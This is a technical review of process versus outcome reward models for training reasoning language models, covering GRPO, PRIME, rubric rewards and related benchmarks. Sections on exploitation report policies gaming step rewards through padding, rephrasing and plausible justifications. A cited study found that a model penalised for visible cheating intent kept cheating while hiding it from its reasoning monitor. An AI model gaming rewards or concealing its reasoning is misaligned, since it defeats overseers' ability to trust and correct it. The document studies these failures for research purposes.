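A common training algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of *G* attempts, and a program or reward model gives each attempt *i* a reward *r_i*. GRPO then calculates how far each reward lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

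This number is the attempt's *advantage*. Training raises the probability of the attempt's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. The policy then generates new attempts and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the policy writes four attempts and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the bad steps in the right attempt as strongly as the good ones.

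Two restraints keep the policy from changing too fast. A cap limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Some developers drop the penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does to encourage exploration. An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from each point in the text. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO training with 64 attempts per question raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

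Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to unusual results, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. If half of 64 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 7.9. This is useful when the policy has just solved a hard problem for the first time, but a lone lucky success is reinforced just as strongly.

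### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all four are right, though there is less left to learn then.

If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *p* = 5%, four attempts all fail 81% of the time and 64 attempts all fail 4% of the time. At *p* = 1%, even 64 attempts all fail 53% of the time. In *VeriGate*, every attempt by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed on 42% of the MATH problems and 79% of a harder set, DAPO-MATH. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39% and 78%. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves out groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong. This keeps them from diluting the updates, but it also means the model doesn't learn from the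 hardest problems.

Step scores can supply the missing training signal. Suppose the four failed attempts have average step scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The policy can learn to write attempts more like the fourth, which may have gone wrong only at the end.

The calculation also magnifies noise. If the average scores were 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, would affect training as much as a difference of 0.6.

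GRPO can also give each step its own advantage. The version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in the group together, then computes each step's advantage as the sum of its own normalised score and those of all later steps. The table applies this to the two trajectories from the previous section, A with one bad step and B with none.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
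| A, step score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A, advantage | −0.55 | −1.17 | −1.78 | 0.62 |
| B, step score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| B, advantage | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | |

The bad third step gets the strongest penalty. The two sound steps before it also get negative advantages, because the sum includes the steps after them. The fourth step gets a small reward even if it depends on the third. If A had the wrong answer and B the right one, outcome supervision would give every step in A an advantage of −1 and every step in B an advantage of 1. Step scores therefore locate the failure better than outcome supervision does, though not exactly.

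*VeriGate* uses step scores only for questions on which every attempt fails. If some attempts are right and others wrong, it trains on the final answers as usual, which prevents PRM errors from overriding the answer key. The paper reports that average accuracy on six mathematics test sets improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

But the PRM is least reliable on the questions that the policy always fails. *VeriGate* found that the product of the step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. *VeriGate* also adds up the raw step scores from each step onwards before comparing attempts, which favours long ones. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps that each score 0.8 and another has six that each score 0.5. At the first step, the sums are 2.4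 and 3.0, so training rewards the opening of the weaker attempt more.

### Rewarding progress

Adding up correctness scores encourages padding in training, just as it does in best-of-N selection. An alternative is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.2 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The rewards are then +0.2, −0.3 and +0.7. They add up to 0.6, which is the final chance minus the starting chance. This holds for any number of steps, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. A step that leaves the chance unchanged gets a reward of zero. A policy also gains nothing by making a mistake and then fixing it, because the loss and the recovery cancel out.

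The cancellation also works if the estimated chances are wrong. The total is still the final estimate minus the first one, so the policy can't raise it by padding the middle, but it can raise it by writing an ending that makes success look likely. Checking the actual answer at the end prevents this, provided that someone knows the answer.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues developed this idea into a training method in *Rewarding Progress* (2024, later published at ICLR 2025). They noted that earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved training by only 1–2% over outcome reward models. Their main question was whose chance of success to measure. Using the policy's own chance adds nothing, because a standard training algorithm that rewards right answers already favours steps that raise it. They therefore measured progress with a second model, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from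 each step.

Hardly any step changes the chance of success of a very strong prover, which can solve the problem from almost anywhere, or of a very weak one, which almost always fails. Setlur and colleagues often used as prover a version of the policy that makes *K* attempts and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt, and the prover can always recognise a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. Suppose a good step raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.3. With *K* = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a gain of 0.42. With *K* = 32, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of 0.03. In their search experiments, *K* = 4 worked best.

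They then trained a model to predict this progress and added its predictions to the outcome reward. On MATH problems, policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The best prover for both policies was a fixed 2-billion-parameter model, which they soon outperformed. So a grader may not need to be better at a task than the model it helps train, at least where it can check its attempts against a known answer.

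Scoring steps by progress still doesn't measure their correctness, because an invented pathway that points towards the right answer would get about the same score as a true one.

### Learning step scores from final answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which trains a PRM alongside the policy using only final-answer grades. The PRM is an ordinary language model that starts as a copy of the policy. For each token, its score is

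*β* × ln(probability from the PRM / probability from the reference model),

where *β* is a constant, set to 0.05, and the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy. If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token scores 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The scores of all the tokens add up to a score for the whole attempt, and training adjusts the PRM so that this total predicts whether the answer is right. A token therefore scores well if the PRM has come to associate it with success.

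The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding Wang, Li and colleagues' rollout labels brought no further improvement. PRIME adds the token scores to the outcome reward and updates the PRM after every batch of attempts.

After 240 rounds of training, Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven sets of mathematics and coding problems, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on outcomes. The first policy needed 40% as many rounds as the second to reach the same training reward. Each round took about 28% longer, so training was about twice as fast overall.

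They also tested a PRM trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling right attempts from wrong ones began high and then declined as the policy changed. PRMs that they kept updating became more accurate. This is good evidence against training a policy for long on a fixed PRM, but the need for updates is a serious problem for PRMs that depend on experts. PRIME can update its PRM easily because a program checks the answers, whereas a biologist would have to label new steps every time the policy learned a new way of writing.

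PRIME gives high scores to steps that tend to accompany right answers. The PRM gets no signal that a step is false, so a kind of false statement that usually accompanies lucky guesses will score well. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as applying only to tasks with two possible outcomes, although Cui and colleagues rewarded code by the share of tests it passed. The paper's method scores whole actions, such as tool calls, and learns from pairs of attempts in which one did better than the other. This could suit data analysis better, because an analysis can be partly right.

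### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a PRM to estimate *h_t*, the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step *t*, given that it was right until then. The reward for the step is

*r_t* = ln(1 − *h_t*).

The three steps in the earlier first-error example have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, so their rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −1.20. These add up to −1.53, the logarithm of the 22% chance that no step is wrong. No reward is above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total.

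They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these rewards and compared it with policies trained in other ways. The averages below weight their six sets of mathematics problems equally. The PURE method values a step by the lowest score still to come instead of by the sum of those scores.

| Reward during training | Uses the answer key during policy training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | No | 36.9% |
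| PURE | No | 42.2% |
| Conditional reward model | No | 48.5% |
| Final answers only | Yes | 43.7% |
| PRIME | Yes | 44.5% |
| PURE and final answers | Yes | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model and final answers | Yes | 49.7% |

Surprisingly, training with the conditional reward model worked better than training on the answer key. Much of that lead comes from two sets of 30 problems each, and on one of them the lead was four problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points. The reward model had learned from Wang, Li and colleagues' labels, which depend on known answers, so the method still needs an answer key, but at an earlier stage.

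Another assumption matters more in science. Zhang, Shan and colleagues define reasoning as having gone wrong once it can no longer reach the right answer, so their training treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. An analysis that gave a false mechanism but reached the correct "yes" by luck would be treated as error-free.

### How policies exploit step scores

A policy *exploits* a reward when it raises its score without getting better at the task. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy on a standard PRM. Its reward rose quickly, but its solutions grew longer and more repetitive, and its accuracy on new problems fell. The PRM evidently scored a repeated statement about as highly as a useful one. They did not see this pattern when they trained with their conditional reward model.

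Repetition increases the total reward because the algorithm adds up the scores of later steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that adding up imperfect scores also adds up their errors, so a policy can learn to produce the kinds of step that the PRM overrates. PURE avoids this by using the lowest later score, which another safe remark cannot raise.

Some exploits produce text with no errors. Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance, and the resulting policies only rephrased the question. The prover could still solve the rephrased problem, so every rephrasing scored well. In a data analysis, a model might similarly describe the file, list its columns and restate the aim without deciding which cells to compare.

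Rules that prevent padding can also discourage useful steps, because when every step risks a penalty, a policy can reduce its total penalty by taking fewer steps. In the carrier-risk example, suppose the PRM assigns a 10% chance of error to the step that compares the test's sensitivity between ancestry groups. Under conditional reward modelling, that step incurs a penalty of 0.11. If the PRM does not penalize the analyst for pooling the controls without this comparison, omitting it incurs no penalty, and training would discourage the one check that the analysis needed.

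A policy can also learn to add justifications to bad choices. "I pooled the controls from all groups to increase statistical power" sounds better than "I pooled the controls", and pooling does have that advantage. If the PRM scores the longer sentence higher, the policy will write such justifications more often, and the sensitivity estimate will be just as wrong. These justifications are harder to notice as a problem than repetition, because they may persuade a human reader too.

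GRPO offers some protection because it compares attempts within a group. *VeriGate* proves that its advantages stay the same if a policy's new habit shifts or rescales all the cumulated scores for a question in the same way. A stock phrase that adds 0.1 to each score therefore gives no advantage once every attempt contains it. But while only some attempts contain the phrase, those attempts score above the group average, and training spreads it to the rest.

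In mathematics, developers can spot exploitation by comparing the PRM's scores with an answer key. In *VeriGate*, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers stayed flat. Someone training on real scientific questions with unknown answers would see only the rising scores. Developers could make the same comparison in science by keeping a set of simulated problems, whose answers are known, out of training.

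### DeepSeek-R1's objections and the replies

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on final answers, and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. It added that a model trained with a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, and that retraining the PRM takes extra computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

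Later work addresses some of these problems. PRIME scores tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and it needs no step labels. It also retrains the PRM in each round, which adds 28% to the time. Zhang, Shan and colleagues' results suggest that exploitation isn't inevitable. However, these experiments used mathematics and coding problems and policies of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show whether step scores would be worth using at that model's scale.

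Most of the replies also keep the answer key and add step scores to it, and how they combine the two determines which mistakes training can correct. The table shows four attempts at one question, with different final answers and average step scores. The last three columns give each attempt's advantage under GRPO. The mixed reward adds half the step score to the outcome reward, and the conditional reward does so only if the answer is right.

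| Attempt | Answer | Average step score | Outcome only | Mixed | Step score only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Right | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Lucky guess | Right | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Late mistake | Wrong | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.74 | −0.99 |
| Poor throughout | Wrong | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −0.99 |

The mixed reward distinguishes between the two wrong attempts and between the two right ones, but good-looking steps can make up for a wrong answer if step scores count for too much. With average step scores between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as their weight is below 1. At a weight of 3, the attempt with a late mistake would earn 2.4 and the lucky guess only 2.2.

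Rewarding steps only when the answer is right removes that risk at any weight, since a wrong attempt always gets zero reward. The policy again learns nothing, though, when every attempt fails. *VeriGate*'s rule helps in that case, but in a group like this one it would give the same advantages as outcome supervision.

The lucky guess keeps a positive advantage under all these rules because the two wrong attempts lower the average. Now suppose all four answers are right, but two attempts are sound and two are lucky. Outcome supervision gives all four an advantage of zero, and so does *VeriGate*, which treats the question as solved. The mixed and conditional rewards give the sound attempts an advantage of 1 and the lucky ones −1. Groups like this should be common on yes-or-no questions, where a policy can often guess the answer. A developer who wants better reasoning, and not only more right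 answers, therefore has most reason to use step scores on questions the policy already answers correctly. But the PRM must then recognise bad steps behind right answers, which PRMs trained on rollout labels do poorly.

### Grading the reasoning and grading the work

Training on step scores assumes that improving the written steps also improves how the model reaches its answer, but Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the steps may not show how the network reached it. A model might arrive at "yes" because ARCN1 responds to many knockdowns, then write a pathway that supports that answer. In that case, correcting the pathway would not change how the model chose its answer.

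*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) provides direct evidence of such gaps. Researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to some of the questions they gave models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention the hint. The models they tested are now old, so the rates may have changed.

Training on the written reasoning could widen the gap. A policy can raise its step scores by reasoning better or by writing reasoning that the grader prefers, and training rewards both. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and penalised it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but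 no longer wrote about it, which made its reasoning less useful to anyone checking it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that it now withholds the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before responding, from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This rules out the most direct way of training a model to write reasoning that a grader scores highly. It does not guarantee that the reasoning is honest, because training on the final result also changes how the model reasons and writes.

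This practice conflicts with process supervision only when the graded steps are the private reasoning. That was usual in mathematics, where the reasoning and the solution were the same text. PRIME scores every token, so it also grades any private reasoning in the policy's output, although no person or language model reads that reasoning for errors.

Besides its reasoning, a model doing a scientific analysis produces code, tool calls and their outputs, and reported decisions, such as which cells it compared and why, all of which can be graded. A developer could let the model think in an ungraded space, have it submit its work in steps, and score only those steps. The grader would then miss mistakes that appear only in the private reasoning. But any mistake that changes the result has to be somewhere in the work, for instance in a line of code that pools the controls.

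A model's visible work can also be misleading, because the model can learn to give reasons that sound good. But a grader can check many of these reasons against the log, which isn't possible for claims about what the model was thinking. For example, if the model writes that it pooled the controls because sensitivity did not differ between ancestry groups, the grader can look in the log to see whether it ran that comparison and what it found.

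## Measured effects on errors in mathematics and general reasoning

Most experiments with PRMs in mathematics have measured only final-answer error, because a program can do this quickly by comparing answers with a key. Reasoning error takes much longer to measure, since someone has to read each solution and look for a wrong step.

Researchers who measure both rates can combine them. If a model gets a share *E* of problems wrong, and a share *R* of its right answers come from reasoning with a wrong step, then (1 − *E*)(1 − *R*) of its solutions are correct throughout.

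### School problems

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,319 school word problems. One version learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Another learned to imitate full solutions that people wrote. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the model learns from every step, although nobody grades the steps.

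At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. The model trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the model trained on human solutions got 22.3% wrong. To measure reasoning errors, annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per model. They found a wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. By the formula above, about 61% of the first model's solutions and 69% of the second's had a correct answer and no wrong steps.

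The table adds versions that used a reward model to choose among the 96 solutions, to train the policy, or both.

| What the policy learned from | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
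| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The reasoning error rates are rough estimates because the annotators sometimes disagreed. The 19.8% is an average over annotators. It would be 7.9% if a solution counted as wrong only when both annotators said so, and 31.7% if one was enough. The version trained on human solutions did better by either standard, at 4.8% and 18.0%. The differences among the lowest rates mean little, since the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution out of 200.

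The ORM reduced reasoning error almost as much as the PRM, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Wrong steps can more easily lead to the right answer on a yes-or-no question in biology, so training on final answers would do less to teach an ORM to check the steps.

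The comparison between the ORM and the PRM is also confounded, because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters and then learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. The experiment therefore mainly shows what a small number of step labels adds to an ORM.

Training on the PRM's scores also improved the policy's single attempts, but only slightly more than training on final answers did. The model trained on human solutions got 41.1% of the problems wrong when it wrote only its most probable solution. Further training lowered this to 35.0% with final answers, 34.4% with PRM scores, and 31.2% with ORM scores.

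Better reasoning may make it easier to tell which answers to distrust. Uesato and colleagues let the model trained on human solutions skip the 30% of problems on which the PRM was least confident, and its final-answer error on the rest fell roughly fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For the model trained on final answers, using an ORM, error fell only threefold. They suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are usually sound, but did not test this explanation.

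### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to select solutions, not to train the policy. A model based on GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from MATH. The solution that the PRM scored highest had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, a final-answer error rate of 21.8%. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. Nobody checked the reasoning in the selected solutions, so these results don't show whether the PRM reduced reasoning error.

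A weak reward model can do worse when it has more solutions to choose from, because a wrong one is more likely to get the highest score. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions increased, while the PRM's did not.

The two reward models were trained on different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, and the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained several reward models on the same solutions and varied only the labels. For some models, the large PRM labeled each step up to the first error. For others, it gave the whole solution one label, which was "correct" only if it judged every step correct. The remaining models used labels based on checking the final answer.

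Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat answer checks, probably because answer checks reward solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Step labels avoid this problem too, and they did better still because they also locate the error. All the step labels came from a single model, so they were probably more consistent than human labels would be, and the benefit of human labels could be smaller.

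The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between step and outcome labels. In that experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. Uesato and colleagues had step labels on 1,560 solutions, compared with about 75,000 in PRM800K.

### Right answers without a derivation

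Some solutions give the right answer without a valid derivation. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73. The paper calls such a jump a "Miracle Step".

Annotators examined flawed solutions with right answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained on final answers, and identified six kinds of fault. The most common, with 34 of the 131 cases, was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Miracle Steps accounted for 21 cases.

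The right answer in a Miracle Step may come from memory. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other faults. Answers on AIME, one of the competitions they used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. A model that reanalyses a well-known biological dataset could similarly recall the published finding and write an analysis that arrives at it.

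To discourage such solutions, Mang and colleagues used *rubrics*, marking schemes written for individual problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with instructions to accept any valid method but require a justification for each step of the argument. A smaller model, trained to apply the rubrics, gives each solution a single score, so the policy gets feedback on its reasoning as a whole but not on individual steps. The method is therefore a compromise between outcome and process supervision.

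Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with rubric scores and once with final answers, with all other settings the same. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once.

| What counts as success | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
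| Right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Rubric training therefore improved both the answers and the reasoning. But these rates are a poor guide to a typical attempt, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, but rubric training also did better on the other three test sets.

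The types of error also changed. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored conditions fell from 232 to 113. But mistakes that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, such as finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which give more opportunities for small mistakes. These mistakes do little harm in a competition, but another researcher might reuse a wrong intermediate number from a scientific report.

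The main weakness is that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that the reward model learned from, and judged the final results. Mang and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. The reward model was less reliable, since 17.6% of the right-answer solutions to which it gave full marks had faulty reasoning. An existing PRM was worse at detecting such solutions, with an F1 of 0.38 compared with 0.69, but it had no rubric.

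Both training runs had 200 steps, but rubric training took more computation because a second model had to write an assessment of every solution, the solutions grew longer, and Gemini had to prepare the rubrics and example scores. In a comparison at equal computation, the outcome-trained model would train for longer. Cui and colleagues' comparison of PRIME with outcome supervision comes closer to this because it counted the extra time per round, but PRIME uses no step labels, so the comparison can't measure their effect.

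### Other subjects and code

Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models on American AP exams, which cover university-level material taught in secondary schools, and on the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The exams were too recent to be in the models' training data. For each question, the reward model chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | ORM | PRM |
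|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM did best on every exam, although its step labels came only from mathematics. It answered about 27 more questions correctly than majority voting, but 17 of these were AMC questions. On the 105 chemistry and physics questions, it answered about seven more correctly than majority voting and about 11 more than the ORM. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the PRM helps in science, especially since an exam question usually includes the facts and numbers that a data analyst would have to find or check.

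*VersaPRM* (2025) trains a PRM on synthetic reasoning from many academic subjects, including biology and chemistry. It reports that PRMs can improve answer selection in diverse domains, which addresses a limitation of PRMs trained only on mathematics. It does not establish whether such a PRM would also help train a policy, or how well it would handle harder, open-ended problems, which include most data analyses.

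Chen, Wang and colleagues tested transfer to programming in more detail in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose among programs written by three language models. The table averages their results over four sets of programming problems.

| Model writing the programs | No selection | Majority vote | PRM trained on code | PRM trained on mathematics |
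|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 54.1% | 55.4% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The PRM trained on mathematics was at least as good on average as the one trained on code. One possible reason is that general signs of careful reasoning carry over between mathematics and code. Another is that the code labels were worse. A language model annotated the code solutions, whereas the mathematics labels were kept only if several models agreed on where the error was.

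The benefit also shrank as the programs improved. The mathematics PRM's lead over majority voting fell from 4.6 percentage points for the weakest model to 1.1 for the strongest. On BigCodeBench, one of the four problem sets, both PRMs did slightly worse than majority voting when QwQ wrote the programs.

Chen and colleagues report that the PRM gave higher scores to responses that reconsidered their earlier work. If this preference explains the transfer, it could also help in data analysis, but it would not supply facts about the field, such as that healthy heart cells contain many mitochondria. The experiment had no ORM for comparison. It also measured only the finished programs, so it can't show whether the steps behind them were sound.

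### The case for outcome supervision

Developers have made large gains without step labels. Yang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on automatically checked outcomes has substantially improved reasoning in mathematics and code, citing DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 among the models with strong results. DeepSeek tried PRMs and gave them up, for the reasons given earlier, and OpenAI has not published an account of training o1 with one. This is strong evidence that a model can reach low final-answer error without step labels, though they might still lower the error further.

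It is weaker evidence about reasoning error. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 problems that their small model had solved only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the set was deliberately difficult, and newer models may do better. But the results show that a capable model can still reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

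*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for outcome supervision. It assumes that each step earns a reward but that the data record only the total. Suppose an analysis has two steps, with a choice of two methods at each. At the first step, method A earns 0.5 and method B earns 0.1. At the second, method C earns 0.4 and method D earns 0.2. The totals are then 0.9 for A and C, 0.7 for A and D, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.3 for B and D. Replacing A with B always lowers the total by 0.4, so a learner can work out from the totals alone that A is the better first step.

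Their main theorem extends this idea to longer trajectories. The learner picks the step-reward function whose totals best fit the data, then uses it to estimate how well a new policy would do. Apart from a constant factor, the error of that estimate is at most

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × ln(*M*/*δ*) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of recorded trajectories, *M* is the number of candidate reward functions, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation.

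The result is surprising because of the form of *C*. Suppose there are 40 steps with two options each, the choices in the data are random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, every action the policy takes appears in half of the data, so *C* is 2. The policy's full sequence of 40 choices would appear only once in about a trillion trajectories. Jia and colleagues show that data covering the individual actions is enough for outcome supervision, which researchers had thought might need data covering whole sequences. They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, not from a shortage of information in the outcomes.

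This advantage largely disappears if the situation includes everything the model has written so far, as it usually does for a language model. Each history is then a separate situation, so covering the last step requires covering the whole sequence, and *C* is again about a trillion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a training method that treats each token as an action. A language model can generalise between similar histories, but the theorem doesn't show how much that would help.

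Adding up step rewards also fits many analyses badly. Suppose an analysis uses method A or B, then C or D, and only A followed by C gives the right answer. Replacing A with B lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 if C follows but changes nothing if D follows, so no fixed reward for each method fits the data. The learner could assign the whole reward to the last step and make that reward depend on all the earlier steps, but this amounts to an ORM and brings back the coverage problem.

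The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data were collected in advance. Jia and colleagues leave open the case in which a policy keeps generating new attempts as it learns, as GRPO does. Because the bound depends on *H*, going from 6 steps to 40 would take about 300 times as many trajectories to keep the bound the same, although the actual error could be well below it.

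They also prove two results about step rewards computed from rollouts. If each step's reward is how much it raises a policy's expected result, the best policy under that reward is also the best under the original reward, whichever policy produces the rollouts. If the reward is instead the expected result after the step, training can favour a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best, out of a maximum of one point. This fits Setlur and colleagues' observation that policies trained with the second kind of reward learned to rephrase the question.

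None of these results helps with reasoning errors if the outcome is only a final answer. A solution that reaches "yes" through an invented pathway earns the full reward, and more outcome data would not change that. The outcome would have to include a judgement of the reasoning, as Mang and colleagues' rubric scores do. Rubric scores are also closer to what the theorem assumes, because a rubric adds up points for separate parts of a solution.

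## Measured effects on errors in scientific tasks

Experiments with step-level feedback in science are fewer and smaller than those in mathematics. In their June 2026 Sci-PRM paper, Zhao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with outcome supervision. They trained two copies of the same model, one with rewards from an ORM and the other with rewards from Sci-PRM, and tested both on four sets of questions.

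### Training and selecting with Sci-PRM

The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO using eight attempts per question. BioProBench has questions about laboratory protocols, ChemBench about chemistry, MSEarth about earth science, and Mol-Instructions about proteins and other molecules. The last column of the table shows how much lower the error rate was with Sci-PRM than with the ORM.

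| Test set | Before training | Trained with ORM | Trained with Sci-PRM | Relative cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench | 61.04 | 68.74 | 69.63 | 3% |
| MSEarth | 49.21 | 52.12 | 53.72 | 3% |
| ChemBench | 60.13 | 65.18 | 68.90 | 11% |
| Mol-Instructions | 37.53 | 40.23 | 54.62 | 24% |

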